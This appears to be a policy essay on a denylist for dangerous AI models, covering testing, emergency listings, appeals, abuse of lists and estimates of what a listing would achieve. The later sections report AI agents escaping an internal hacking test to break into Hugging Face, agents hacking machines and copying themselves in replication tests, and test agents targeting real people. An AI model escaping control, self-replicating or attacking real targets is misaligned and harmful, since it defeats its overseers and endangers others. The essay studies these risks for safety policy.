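The panel could order tests today, but its hardest task would be to decide what results justify a listing. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, see no technological hurdles to evaluations by governments or third parties, but they say it will still take significant effort to define measurable capability levels that should trigger a response.

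The Fable case had this problem. Anthropic says governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, and is drafting one with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack takes and how easily people can find the technique. A panel could apply the first three criteria to a whole model, but the fourth would reveal little about an open-weight model because users can remove its safeguards.

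The capability a model adds to what is already available matters most. If users can get the same help from ten unlisted models, blocking this one has drawbacks and almost no benefit. Testers should compare the model with the best ones that anyone can already download, after removing the safeguards from all of them. If Anthropic's results are correct, the evidence against Fable would have failed this test.

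A model's willingness to answer dangerous questions is not enough to justify listing it. MacCarthy describes a demonstration in which Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model without guardrails how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. A panel would also need to know whether the instructions were correct and whether they went beyond published material. Biologists could judge much of this from the text, but a complete test would require making the virus.

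Tests are also better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe, since testers may not have asked the right question or may have asked it badly. This suits a denylist, whose maintainer has to prove that a model is dangerous, but models whose dangers nobody has found yet stay off the list.

Whoever pays the testers may influence the result. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* objects that under Anthropic's draft, AI companies could pay the evaluators who judge them. The White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. The auditors' reports could be useful to a panel, but an auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason to be lenient. To avoid this, companies could pay a common fee to the maintainer, which would then choose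 the testers. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, which would remove the payment problem but make the evidence depend on the government's independence.

### Emergency listings, appeals and removal

In an emergency, three panel members could list a model for 72 hours. The full panel could extend the listing once, for up to 30 days, while testing continued. The entry would contain its own expiry date, so machines would automatically stop enforcing it unless the panel confirmed it. Under these rules, Commerce's order would have ended on 15 June unless the panel had extended it.

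American law has a similar rule for film censorship. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a censor may hold back a film only briefly before going to court, and must prove there that the film is not protected speech. A government that made an emergency list compulsory might have to meet the same standard if courts treated models as speech.

The panel also needs a threshold for emergencies. The AI Kill Switch Act's threshold requires 10 deaths or $100 million in damage to have already happened, although the bill also covers models that escape control before they hurt anyone. With an open-weight model, waiting for deaths would give people time to make thousands of copies. Anthropic's draft covers foreseeable harm, which is better because it allows earlier action, but a model likely to kill 40 people would fall below its threshold. Credible evidence of a new and serious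 danger should be enough for a three-day listing, because a mistaken listing would soon expire.

GIFCT has an emergency procedure for attacks that the attacker films or streams. GIFCT declares an incident, its members quickly share hashes of the footage, and GIFCT later declares the incident over. Emergency powers over a model list would need the same clear end, so that nobody kept using them after the facts were known.

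Appeals should go to people who took no part in the listing. After a human-rights audit in 2014, the IWF strengthened its outside oversight, and a retired judge has since led inspections of its work. Someone whose content it lists can ask for a reassessment and, if that fails, an independent decision. A model list could have a similar appeal body, with a retired judge and two technical experts. It might decide emergency cases in five days and others in 30. Both users and developers should be able to appeal, since Legion LegalTech, not Anthropic, took the Fable order to court.

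The IWF also checks the web addresses on its list every day and removes any that no longer show abuse. Checking a model takes much longer, but the reasons for listing it can also stop applying. Software makers may repair the flaws that the model could exploit, or the listing may become pointless because equally capable models are freely available. The panel should review each entry once a year and remove it unless a majority still supports keeping it.

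Some listings could also take effect in stages, as Chrome's decision on Entrust did. If a model has a serious flaw but poses no immediate danger, machines could block new installations at once and let hospitals or factories run existing ones for another 90 days. The maintainer should link the entry for each altered copy to the case against the original. If the original comes off the list, its copies should come off on the same day, unless the panel has separate evidence against them.

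## How a list can be abused or cause damage

A machine that enforces a denylist will refuse any model on a validly signed copy of the list, whether or not the model belongs there. Some bad entries would be deliberate and others accidental, and the two kinds call for different safeguards. A second reviewer will catch many honest mistakes, but someone who wants a bad entry can mislead or pressure the reviewer.

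| What goes wrong | How it would show | Main safeguard | What the safeguard costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deliberate** | | | |
| Government lists a model for its political content | Vague reasons, or none | Narrow mandate and public reasons | New kinds of danger stay off the list until somebody widens the mandate |
| Company excludes a rival | Listings repeatedly help the same company | Members with a conflict step aside | Fewer experts vote |
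| Somebody nominates a harmless model | Testers can't reproduce the evidence | Tests on the exact file | Hours or weeks of delay |
| State disables models in another country | Models stop in one country only | National countersignature | Slower listings, and governments can shield their own models |
| Intruder signs a harmful list | Popular models stop with no case against them | Several signers | Slower emergency listings |
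| **Accidental** | | | |
| Maintainer makes a wrong entry | Many successful complaints | Pausing disputed entries | Dangerous models may run during a pause |
| Fingerprint matches a harmless derivative | Complaints about models with the same parent | Automatic blocking of exact matches only | Altered copies run until somebody finds them |
| Hospital or utility loses a model it needs | Failure at the next restart | Staged start or local override | The model keeps running there |

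With no general list of AI models in use, the precedents come from lists of websites, pictures and videos.

### Political listings and Apple's abandoned plan

A government could list a model for political reasons without faking any evidence, by extending the definition of danger to "threats to public order" and then listing models that answer questions about a banned party. Some governments have a motive to do this. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops ways to control the use of data and models, points out in *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* that people who run Chinese open-weight models abroad can bypass or alter the restrictions that developers added to comply with Chinese information controls. A compulsory denylist would give a government a way to block these uncensored versions at home.

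In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would compare photos with hashes of known child abuse images before uploading them to iCloud. Apple planned to use only hashes that child-safety organisations in at least two countries had supplied, and to have staff examine an account only after about 30 matches. Critics argued that governments could order Apple to search for other pictures, such as protest posters. Apple promised to refuse, but postponed the plan within a month and dropped it in 2022.

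The comparison holds for the basic worry, because in both cases a device checks its owner's files against a list that somebody else controls, and the owner can't tell what a hash stands for. But Apple's system would have reported people to the company, whereas a model check can block a file without telling anybody. Apple also needed hashes that recognised altered pictures, and researchers soon produced unrelated images with the same hash. Nobody can do that with SHA-256. Because Apple never launched the system, the episode shows how strongly people distrust such a mechanism but can't show how often governments would abuse it.

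A narrow mandate would help most against political listings. The maintainer's rules could limit the list to models that add substantially to a user's ability to carry out, say, a biological or cyber attack, and require every entry to cite the rule it relies on. To list a model for political reasons, the maintainer would then have to give an obviously false reason or publicly change the rules. But a dangerous model of a kind nobody foresaw would stay off the list while the maintainer debated an amendment.

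### Secret lists in Australia and in counter-terrorism

In 2009 the Australian government was proposing to make internet providers block a secret list of websites kept by the communications regulator, ACMA. That March, WikiLeaks published what it said was the list. According to Associated Press' *Australian Internet 'blacklist' prompts concern* (2009), it contained about 2,400 addresses. Many were clearly for child pornography, but others belonged to a dentist's office, a kennel and a consultancy for school canteens. The government denied that this was the official list but admitted that some sites were on both. It said the official list had about 1,000 addresses on the same date.

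A manager at the dentist's office said ACMA had confirmed that her site was on its list but had not explained why. The reason may have been that, more than a year earlier, hackers had redirected the site's visitors to an adult website. ACMA told the canteen consultant that her site was not listed, but she could not verify this. EFA, an Australian digital-rights group, reported that a more recent leaked copy of the list included WikiLeaks itself. Its inclusion looks like retaliation against a critic, although WikiLeaks had by then published hundreds of addresses of illegal sites.

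A checksum list would avoid some of these problems because each entry applies to one file, whereas an entry for a web address still applies after the owner has removed the offending material. If hackers replaced a developer's model with a harmful one and the maintainer listed the replacement, the original would still run. If developers could read the list, they could also check it for their own models' checksums. But a checksum, like a web address, does not show why somebody listed it.

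EFA argued that a leak was inevitable once every internet provider had the list. A model list on millions of machines would leak too, so the maintainer should expect everyone to see it. But publishing the reasons for a listing can help attackers, because a notice that a model is unusually good at cyberattacks would also advertise it to them. The maintainer can omit the details but can't explain a listing without giving some idea of what the model can do.

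The shared database run by GIFCT, the technology companies' counter-terrorism forum, is a longer-lasting example of secrecy. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) gives totals of about 2.4 million hashes in the database and 39 member platforms. The American digital-rights group CDT (2020) and 17 other organisations criticised the database in a letter to the founding companies. They said that nobody outside the member companies could see what the hashes represented or check whether the database was suppressing lawful speech or evidence of war crimes. They also said that governments were gaining influence over it. Each company could decide whether to remove a match, but the groups expected small companies to remove every match automatically because they could not afford to review them.

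The criteria for inclusion were also vague. Just Security reported that when the database held about 300,000 hashes, 72 per cent of them were in the category "glorification of terrorist acts", which it called one of the most ambiguous. GIFCT has since commissioned recommendations on accuracy and transparency and planned to implement them during 2025, according to its *Hash-Sharing Database Review*.

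These criticisms mostly apply to a model list too. "Dangerous capability" could be stretched as far as "glorification", and a small cloud company would probably block every entry without testing it. A compulsory list would remove even the choice that GIFCT's members have. However, GIFCT's database also contains hashes designed to match similar images, so some of its possible errors would not arise with exact checksums. It is also easier to retest a model's capabilities than to reassess a video's meaning, if somebody has kept the model.

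The groups asked for an outside audit and a repository of the hashed material. The maintainer of a model list could keep a copy of every listed model for auditors and the appeal body. At a terabyte each, 1,000 models would fill a petabyte, which a well-funded body could afford to store. But the archive would hold the most dangerous models anyone had found, so it would need strong protection against theft.

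Abandoning shared lists has its own risks. Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025) summarises a discussion among people who work on human rights and technology. They worried about government pressure and lists gradually being used for new purposes, but one participant thought the risks to human rights, particularly for children, were probably greater without such databases. That argument is strongest for material that is always harmful, so it supports Thorn's list of abusive image models more than it supports a list of general-purpose models.

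### Rivals and false nominations

A company could try to exclude a rival through the list's criteria as well as through individual cases. For example, developers that keep their weights private could push for a rule that treats the ability to retrain a model as a danger in itself. Every competing open-weight model would then fail. The evidence in each case could be accurate, so the bias would show only in who proposed the rule and who gained from it.

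A panel of nine becomes easier to control if members with a conflict of interest step aside. A two-thirds majority of the full panel is six votes, but if four members withdraw, four votes are enough. Replacing them with reserves would prevent this, although the reserves would need time to study the case.

A false nomination is easier to arrange. Somebody could retrain a harmless model to give dangerous answers, then submit those answers with the checksum of the original. Independent testers would catch this when they downloaded the file with that checksum and found that it behaved differently. The danger is greatest in an emergency, when the panel may act before the tests are complete. A competitor might want only a 72-hour ban, which it could get by sending in an alarming report on the day of a rival's product launch. Reproducing one important result on the exact file before an emergency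 vote would stop most such attempts and take perhaps a few hours.

False nominations could also waste the maintainer's time. If checking each nomination took two hours, 1,000 of them would occupy one full-time reviewer for 50 weeks. The maintainer could suspend nominators who repeatedly submit bad nominations, but it might then miss a valid one from a careless source.

### Cutting off another country

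The American order against Claude Fable 5 stopped access to the model in every country, though foreign customers had no say in it. Anthropic described the model as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The company supports a government power to block unsafe models, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in law, with decisions based on technical facts.

Developers can partly protect themselves against a forced shutdown by downloading an open-weight model and running it themselves. OpenMined mentions reports that the US government's power over hosted models is pushing some developers towards open weights, because no company can then be forced to switch the model off. A list enforced in GPU drivers or chips would weaken that protection. A government that controlled the list could use it to block the models that another country's banks or power companies used.

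A government might be able to block every model in a country without naming any of them on a list. If machines there refuse to load models without a current list, the government could stop updates from reaching them and wait for the old list to expire. If each list is valid for seven days, with a seven-day grace period, the machines would begin refusing every model within two weeks.

Giving each country its own key would remedy both problems. Machines there would enforce a new entry only if the national authority had also signed it, and the authority could extend an old list if updates stopped. But an urgent listing that the maintainer signed in an hour might then wait days for a national signature, and governments could protect their own companies' models indefinitely by refusing to sign. Getting rival countries to take part at all probably requires accepting these delays and refusals.

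### An intruder with the signing keys

Someone who stole a list could do the most damage by adding a model that many people use. Requiring signatures from five of the nine holders makes such a theft unlikely, and a staged release limits how many machines the entry affects at first. Each machine could also refuse to enforce a new entry against a model it had used regularly for the past month unless eight holders had signed.

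If blocking an established model required eight signatures, an intruder with only five keys could block unfamiliar models but not established ones. Collecting eight signatures would often take more than an hour. That delay seems reasonable for the models whose sudden loss would do the most damage, but it would also slow the blocking of a popular model that turned out to be dangerous.

### The Wikipedia listing of 2008

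A list can also do harm when its maintainer follows the rules. In December 2008 the IWF listed a Wikipedia article about a 1976 rock album, because its analysts judged the cover photograph to be a potentially illegal indecent image of a child. Most large British internet providers used the list.

According to the IWF's annual report, quoted in McIntyre (2009), *IWF Annual Report*, some providers then sent all their customers' Wikipedia traffic through the same filtering equipment, so thousands of people appeared to Wikipedia as one user. Wikipedia could no longer block individual vandals, and anonymous users in Britain could no longer edit. After Wikipedia complained, the IWF reviewed the listing with police officers, who agreed with the original assessment. The IWF's board still removed the page from the list, four days after it was added. The board cited the image's age and wide availability,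 and admitted that the IWF's efforts had "had the opposite effect" to the one intended, according to The Register (2008).

A checksum match doesn't reroute anybody's traffic, so the technical accident has no exact equivalent for AI models. The closest risk is listing a file that many models share, such as a tokenizer. A staged start would reveal that error while it affected only a few machines.

The IWF and the police twice found that the image met the legal test. In the appeal, only the board considered whether the listing was worth the damage. An appeal body for a model list should therefore consider the effects of an entry as well as its accuracy. But if it could remove a correct entry because too many people depended on the model, developers would have an incentive to make their models indispensable before anyone examined them.

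Wikipedia's size also contributed to the quick reversal, because its users noticed at once and newspapers reported the story. A model with 200 users might stay wrongly listed for much longer.

### A wrong entry at Meta

Meta, the owner of Facebook, keeps internal banks of hashes that it uses to remove images automatically. A reviewer wrongly added a cartoon criticising police violence in Colombia to one of these banks. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation, examined the case in *Colombian police cartoon* (2022). Meta's procedure required two reviewers to agree on each entry in this kind of bank, but the cartoon was still added.

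Of the 215 people who appealed the removal of their posts, 210 won. Each successful appeal restored one post but left the cartoon in the bank, so Meta's systems kept removing other copies. The appeals triggered an automatic alert to engineers, but nobody had reviewed the entry by the time the Board took up the case a month later.

Meta said in its response, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, that more of its teams would adopt an "appeals circuit breaker". This pauses an entry for staff review after a small number of successful appeals, if a large enough share of the appeals have succeeded. Meta declined to publish error rates for individual banks, arguing that they would be confusing without context.

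The Meta case closely resembles a wrong entry in a checksum list, because one mistake affects every copy on every machine. When an appeal succeeds, a maintainer should remove the entry, not just grant the owner an exemption. But Meta noticed a pattern because each affected user knew what had happened and could complain. If an AI program reported only that a model had failed to load, its user might blame the software rather than the list, so the error message should name the entry and explain how to appeal.

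A circuit breaker that pauses disputed entries would be riskier for models. If it counted complaints, people who wanted to use a dangerous model could organise enough complaints to pause its entry. If it counted only successful appeals, it would rarely be needed, because one successful appeal should remove the entry. The maintainer could instead pause a non-emergency entry when several known hospitals or universities reported the same problem.

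Similarity fingerprints would cause far more wrong matches than this kind of clerical error does, which is another reason to have a reviewer check their matches instead of blocking them automatically.

### Losing a model that people need

Suppose a hospital uses an open-weight model to summarise patients' records, and the maintainer correctly adds the model to a denylist because it also helps people design pathogens. The hospital has done nothing wrong. Its copy keeps running until a server restarts, perhaps weeks later and at night, when the staff on duty may not know about the listing.

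A staged start would give the hospital time to find a replacement. If it needed the model immediately, a local override could let a named manager run it for another week, with an automatic report to the maintainer. The override has to work without the maintainer's permission so that the hospital can use it when the maintainer is offline, but this also makes it attractive to a thief. If 5,000 hospitals and utilities each had an override with a 1 in 1,000 chance of misuse in a year, there would be about five cases a year.

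Compensation doesn't weaken the block, but somebody has to pay for it. If 400 organisations each spent $150,000 on replacing a model, the bill would be $60 million. A non-profit maintainer could not afford that, and the risk of such a bill might stop it from listing widely used models. A government fund would solve this problem but leave the maintainer with no financial reason to be careful. The fund could at least publish what each listing had cost. It would also have to decide whether to pay only for mistaken listings, a rule that would leave the hospital in this example with nothing.

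### GLM-5.2 and the attack on Hugging Face

Losing a model can also hurt the people who defend against AI attacks. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, OpenAI later disclosed that the agents were its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. The models had escaped from an internal test of their hacking ability.

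Hugging Face needed to work out what intruders had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that its team first sent the material to leading commercial models, but the companies' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not tell a defender from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. The AI-assisted analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the attack data, including stolen passwords, stayed within the company.

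The case shows the harm excessive filters can do rather than the harm of a wrongful listing, since no list was involved. But GLM-5.2 could plausibly become a candidate for a denylist, because a model that explains attack code without refusing is useful to attackers as well as defenders. If Hugging Face's machines had enforced a list that included it, the defenders would have lost the tool while the attackers carried on. OpenMined says the US government is reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, so such a listing is a real possibility.

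The case is weaker evidence against a narrow list, because Hugging Face might have found another suitable open-weight model and does not say how much damage a delay would have caused. The company also says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advises defenders to prepare for an attack by choosing and vetting a model they can run themselves. Under a model list, they would also need an exemption in advance, since a team in the middle of an attack can't wait a week for approval. However, each exemption adds another place where somebody could steal or misuse the model.

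### The danger of a single switch

A more general objection is that no list this powerful should exist. A mechanism that can stop any AI model on most of the world's machines is valuable to anyone who wants to disrupt hospitals, banks or armies, and increasingly so as these institutions come to depend on AI. Spies and criminals would try to steal it, and politicians would try to control it. Even a trustworthy maintainer could later have worse leaders, or face a government that threatened its staff. If the worst misuse would do more harm than the models on the list, building the switch makes the world less safe.

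Supporters can reply that the list's power can be limited. Each entry can name one exact model and expire unless the panel renews it, and key holders in several countries can share the power to sign. Enforcement points could reject a list with more than ten new entries a day. A thief or a bad government could then do some damage but couldn't block every model at once. Technology companies already have similar power. Microsoft can block software through Windows updates, and CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million machines by mistake.

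These limits reduce the risk, but each has a weakness. If most people use a few popular models, ten entries could cause a widespread outage. A limit on the number of affected machines would work better, but the maintainer would have to know which models everybody runs. Expiry dates help only if the people who renew entries are independent of those who made them. The comparison with Microsoft is also imperfect, because Microsoft loses customers when its updates stop their computers from working, whereas a model list exists to stop software that people want to use.

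The risk also depends on where the check runs. If a hosting site wrongly enforces an entry, users can look for the model elsewhere, but if a chip does so, they may have no alternative. Checks that are harder to avoid make a list more effective as a kill switch and also make its misuse more dangerous. Compulsory enforcement in chips therefore needs much stronger evidence to justify it than a shared list among hosting sites.

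The limits also need protection against changes to the software that enforces them. Suppose nine organisations in different countries sign the list, but one company can update the driver that reads it. That company, or a government with power over it, could remove the ten-entry limit or replace the public keys with its own. To prevent this, the same group of signers would have to approve changes to the driver's checking code, and machines would have to reject any version without their signatures. Urgent security fixes to that code would then have to wait for the signers' approval.

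## Estimating what a listing would achieve

Suppose that a maintainer adds one dangerous open-weight model to a denylist. The effect depends on who uses the model and on whose machines, so a simple estimate divides the users into groups. For each group,

share stopped = c × u × r,

where c is the share of the group's use that takes place on machines that check the list, u is the share of those machines with a current list, and r is the share of the copies on them that the list recognises. Multiplying each group's result by its share of total use, then adding the groups, gives the share of use that the listing stops. Weighting the groups by expected harm instead gives the share of harm that it prevents.

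### A worked example

Every input in this table is an assumption.

| Group | Share of use | c | u | r | Stopped | Share of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial hosts | 80% | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 84% | 10% |
| Private servers | 15% | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 9% | 20% |
| Determined attackers | 5% | – | – | – | 0% | 70% |

The listing stops 0.80 × 84% + 0.15 × 9% = 68 per cent of use, but prevents only 0.10 × 84% + 0.20 × 9% = 10 per cent of harm. The results differ so much because the list works best on the users who do the least harm. A maintainer who published only the first figure would make the system look much more effective at preventing harm than it is.

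### Evidence for the inputs

The assumption that commercial hosts account for 80 per cent of use suits a very large model such as Kimi K3, whose 2.8 trillion weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026. Digital Trends, in *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*, puts the files at roughly 1.4 terabytes and expects cloud providers and larger companies to be the first to offer the model at scale. Leung's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* cites a Reuters report that most users are unlikely to run it themselves because of the hardware cost. A model that fits on a laptop would have a different split. If commercial hosts accounted for 40 per cent of its use and private servers for 55 per cent, the listing would stop only 38 per cent of use.

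Private servers are harder to count. Security researchers found 175,000 Ollama servers open to the internet in 130 countries, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 175,000 Publicly Exposed Ollama AI Servers Across 130 Countries* (2026). IT-Administrator's *175.000 Ollama-Instanzen frei zugänglich* adds that the scans covered nearly ten months and that most servers were online only briefly, with a stable core of about 23,000. A machine that is seldom online will often have an old list, so the assumed 60 per cent with a current list may be too high.

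Coverage could also fall as people set up new machines that don't check the list. AI-related infrastructure exposed on the internet grew by 63 per cent in nine months, according to the security company Censys (Sabin, 2026, *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks*). If the number of private servers grew at that rate and none of the new ones checked the list, c would drop from 30 to 18 per cent over the same period.

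Download counts give some idea of the recognition rate. *Darwin Family* (2026), a paper on a small family of merged models, counts about 33,000 downloads of the official files and about 63,600 of copies from other people, mostly in compressed formats. A list with only the official checksums would have matched 34 per cent of these downloads. One uploader's copies accounted for about 45,700 downloads, and adding the checksums of those copies would have raised the share to 81 per cent. These are the developers' own rounded figures for one family, but they suggest that a maintainer could reach the assumed 50 per cent on private servers by following a few popular uploaders.

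### Which inputs matter most

Each row below changes one part of the example and leaves the rest alone.

| Change | Use stopped | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 10% |
| Commercial hosts block every copy | 81% | 12% |
| Twice as many private servers check | 70% | 12% |
| Private servers block every copy | 82% | 28% |
| The list recognises half as many copies everywhere | 34% | 5% |
| The list stops one attacker in ten | 69% | 17% |
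| Harm is split 40/30/30 instead of 10/20/70 | 68% | 36% |
| Half the harm moves to other models | 68% | 5% |

Attackers cause 70 per cent of the harm in this example, so a list that has no effect on them can prevent at most 30 per cent. Stopping one attacker in ten would add seven percentage points to the share of harm prevented, whereas perfect enforcement by commercial hosts would add less than two.

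The estimate depends most on how the harm is divided, which nobody seems to have measured. The 40/30/30 split may be closer to the truth for fraud or harassment, where many unskilled people each do some damage. For a biological attack, nearly all the expected harm might come from a few determined people, in which case a listing would have almost no benefit.

The last row allows for people who switch to a similar model when they lose this one, which they can do quickly. Lambert and Brand found that by January 2026, MiMo-V2-Flash, which Xiaomi released in December 2025, had 27 per cent of the open-model use recorded by OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models.

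### A casual user

A casual user gets a model from a popular site and runs it with the default settings. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that hosting sites can significantly hinder many casual malicious users by removing a model, though motivated people can still find copies elsewhere.

The formula counts only attempts to run a model, so it leaves out people who never find the file. Suppose removal from hosting sites stops 60 per cent of casual newcomers, and checks on their own computers stop 9 per cent of the rest. Together these would stop 1 − 0.40 × 0.91 = 64 per cent of casual newcomers. Only the checks would affect people who downloaded the model before it was listed, so just 9 per cent of them would be stopped.

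Casual users are easier to stop if the model is too big for their computers. They would need a commercial host to use Kimi K3, and the figure for commercial hosts is 84 per cent.

### A commercial service

Commercial hosts start offering an important model almost at once. Nebius, Baseten and Fireworks all had Kimi K3 ready on the day of its release, according to *月之暗面全栈开源Kimi K3，引爆全球开发者社区，登顶“抱抱脸”平台趋势榜榜首* (李, 2026). If most of a model's use goes through a few dozen such companies, emailing each of them might achieve nearly as much as a checksum list. The list would mainly help them find copies their customers had uploaded.

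The 84 per cent is an average over companies that take part and companies that don't. A host that ignores the list can gain customers from hosts that obey it. If 30 per cent of the blocked use moved to such a host, the share stopped in this group would fall from 84 to 59 per cent, and the total from 68 to 48 per cent.

Customers would have less reason to move if they had a safer replacement. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests this in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, which says that developers can slow a released model's spread by halting downloads and make the model obsolete sooner by publishing a safer version.

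### A well-resourced attacker

An attacker with a saved copy, suitable hardware and software that doesn't check the list can ignore the listing, so the example gives this group zero. The listing might still raise the attacker's costs by ruling out commercial hosts, especially for a model as large as Kimi K3.

Zero may be slightly too pessimistic, because some attackers use other people's servers. The security company Rapid7 scanned 7,675 open Ollama servers on 10 November 2026 and found signs of outside access on 55 per cent (Cornelißen, 2026, *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*). Ollama's local interface requires no login, so if the owner opens it to the internet, strangers can run the models on the server and add others. A stranger who can only send requests may be unable to remove a check from the program, though one who controls the whole machine could. If half of the attackers'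 use took place on such servers and the list stopped 9 per cent of that use, the harm prevented would rise from 10 to 13 per cent.

Rapid7 also found 1,817 servers with models loaded from a bare internet address. Hosting sites could not have stopped those transfers, but a check in Ollama might have caught the files when they were loaded.

### An AI agent that copies itself

An AI agent that spreads to other machines would be a new kind of user, because it could choose where it ran. Black, Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models for the ability to spread, using an early set of tests called RepliBench. The models did not pose a credible threat but succeeded at many of the separate steps. AISI later reported that success rates in its tests had risen from under 5 to over 60 per cent in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s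 AISI finds*. The institute still considered models unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and had no evidence of a model trying to replicate spontaneously.

Palisade Research, an American AI safety group, then had agents break into remote computers and start working copies of themselves there. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the success rate of leading models rose from 6 to 81 per cent in a year. An agent based on Qwen 3.6, which has 27 billion weights, left copies in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, taking about 50 minutes for each. But the researchers directed the agents to machines with weak defences. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly points out that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every copy would be very noticeable.

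Smaller models would be less noticeable. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) estimates that small models may be months away from spreading among cheap connected devices such as off-brand Android TV boxes. In Zhou and Freeman's tests at Anthropic, a model with 9 billion weights got itself or another model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion weights could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence, though The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* notes that these tests left out some security steps.

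The value of r would be close to 1 until somebody, or the agent itself, changed the weights. The difficulty is c, because a cheap TV box is very unlikely to check a list.

Suppose that the number of copies doubles every three days. If the list blocks a share s of new copies, the doubling time becomes 3/(1 − s) days. With s at 9 per cent, it is 3.3 days, so growing from one copy to 10,000 takes 44 days instead of 40. Even with s at 50 per cent, the number of copies still doubles every six days.

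Blocking helps much more if owners also remove copies. Growth stops when

(1 − s) × (ln 2)/3 < 1/d,

where d is the average number of days a copy survives. If copies survive for 30 days, the list has to block more than 86 per cent of new ones. If they survive for five days, blocking 14 per cent is enough. The time that maintainers spend on finding infected devices could therefore matter more than improvements to the list.

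The maintainer might also have to list a popular model. Closed models in Palisade's tests could not copy their own weights, so they installed Qwen's instead. If a closed agent spread Qwen like this, blocking those copies would also block everyone who lawfully used the same file.

### From discovery to block

The estimate describes a listing that has already taken effect. The table below adds the time needed for the listing to take effect when someone discovers a model's danger 30 days after its release. It assumes quick testing, an emergency vote, signatures from five key holders, and an hour for a staged rollout.

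The download figures are based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Lambert and Brand counted 2.7 million downloads by day 30 and 6.5 million by day 60, or about 5,300 an hour between those dates. The last two columns show how many times an agent's copies would multiply if nothing stopped them. The slow agent doubles every three days and the fast one every 50 minutes. The fast rate assumes that every copy in Palisade's tests keeps succeeding and never runs out of targets.

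| Time since discovery | Stage | Further downloads | Slow agent | Fast agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | Testers reproduce the danger | 32,000 | × 1.06 | × 150 |
| 8 hours | Panel votes | 42,000 | × 1.08 | × 780 |
| 9 hours | Key holders sign | 48,000 | × 1.09 | × 1,800 |
| 10 hours | Connected machines and hosting sites have the list | 53,000 | × 1.10 | × 4,100 |
| 11 hours | Machines recheck running models | 53,000 | × 1.11 | × 9,400 |
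| 1 week | Isolated sites get the list by hand | 53,000 | × 5 | – |
| 2 weeks | Machines whose owners block updates stop loading models | 53,000 | × 25 | – |

The 53,000 further downloads would add 2 per cent to the 2.7 million that came before. Getting the list out in one hour instead of ten would prevent about 48,000 downloads, while discovering the danger on day 7 instead of day 30 would prevent about 2.3 million. For a model that people spread, early testing would therefore prevent far more downloads than faster signing. These counts are only a rough guide to the number of copies, since automated systems often download the same model repeatedly and one download can supply a whole company.

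Even a listing on the first day would be too late to catch every copy. 李 reports that nearly 3,700 developers were waiting for Kimi K3 half an hour before its release. The model's 1.4 terabytes take about three hours to download at one gigabit a second, so a hosting site that acted within the first hour could interrupt many downloads. A data centre with a connection ten times as fast would have finished in 19 minutes.

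Each hour of delay matters much more with the fast agent, though its growth rate is an extreme case. Palisade's simulator produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours, which the researchers call an upper limit. A panel that had tested the model in advance could skip the first six hours. Machines would then recheck running models at hour 5, when the fast agent's copies would have multiplied by 64 instead of 9,400.

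A single organisation can act faster on its own machines. On 28 July 2026, AISI noticed unusual data transfers during a cyber test and found that some of its agents had been targeting real people and organisations. The *Incident Report* says AISI contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovery. A list maintainer would struggle to match this because it has to persuade a panel and then reach machines that belong to other people.

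### Drills and measurements

Antivirus companies have long used a harmless file called EICAR, which their products treat as a virus so that customers can check that detection works. A maintainer could do the same with a tiny, harmless AI model.

In a drill, the maintainer would list the test model without warning the operators, and participating machines would try to load it every few minutes. Once the new list arrives, they should refuse to load the model, and any machine already running it should shut it down. The maintainer would then remove the entry and check that the model runs again, because a system that blocks quickly but takes days to undo a mistake is dangerous. Machines would also load a second harmless model that has never been listed, to confirm that they don't block everything.

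Other drills should involve the people who would have to respond and simulate likely failures. The maintainer could call the key holders at three in the morning, switch off a download server, or ask an isolated site to install an urgent update by hand. It should run these drills with a test entry and a separate test key, so a mistake can't affect real models.

| Measure | How to obtain it | Suggested target |
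|---|---|---|
| Update coverage | Share of participating machines with the current list after an hour, a day and a week | 95% of connected machines within a day |
| Time to block | Time from the panel's vote until machines refuse the test model | Half within 2 hours, 95% within a day |
| Time to stop | Time until machines shut down a running test model | Within an hour of the update |
| Recognition | Share of a sample of circulating copies that match the list | Depends on the model |
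| Wrongful blocks | Blocks that turn out to be mistaken, and the time taken to undo them | Fewer than 1 in a million loads, undone within a day |

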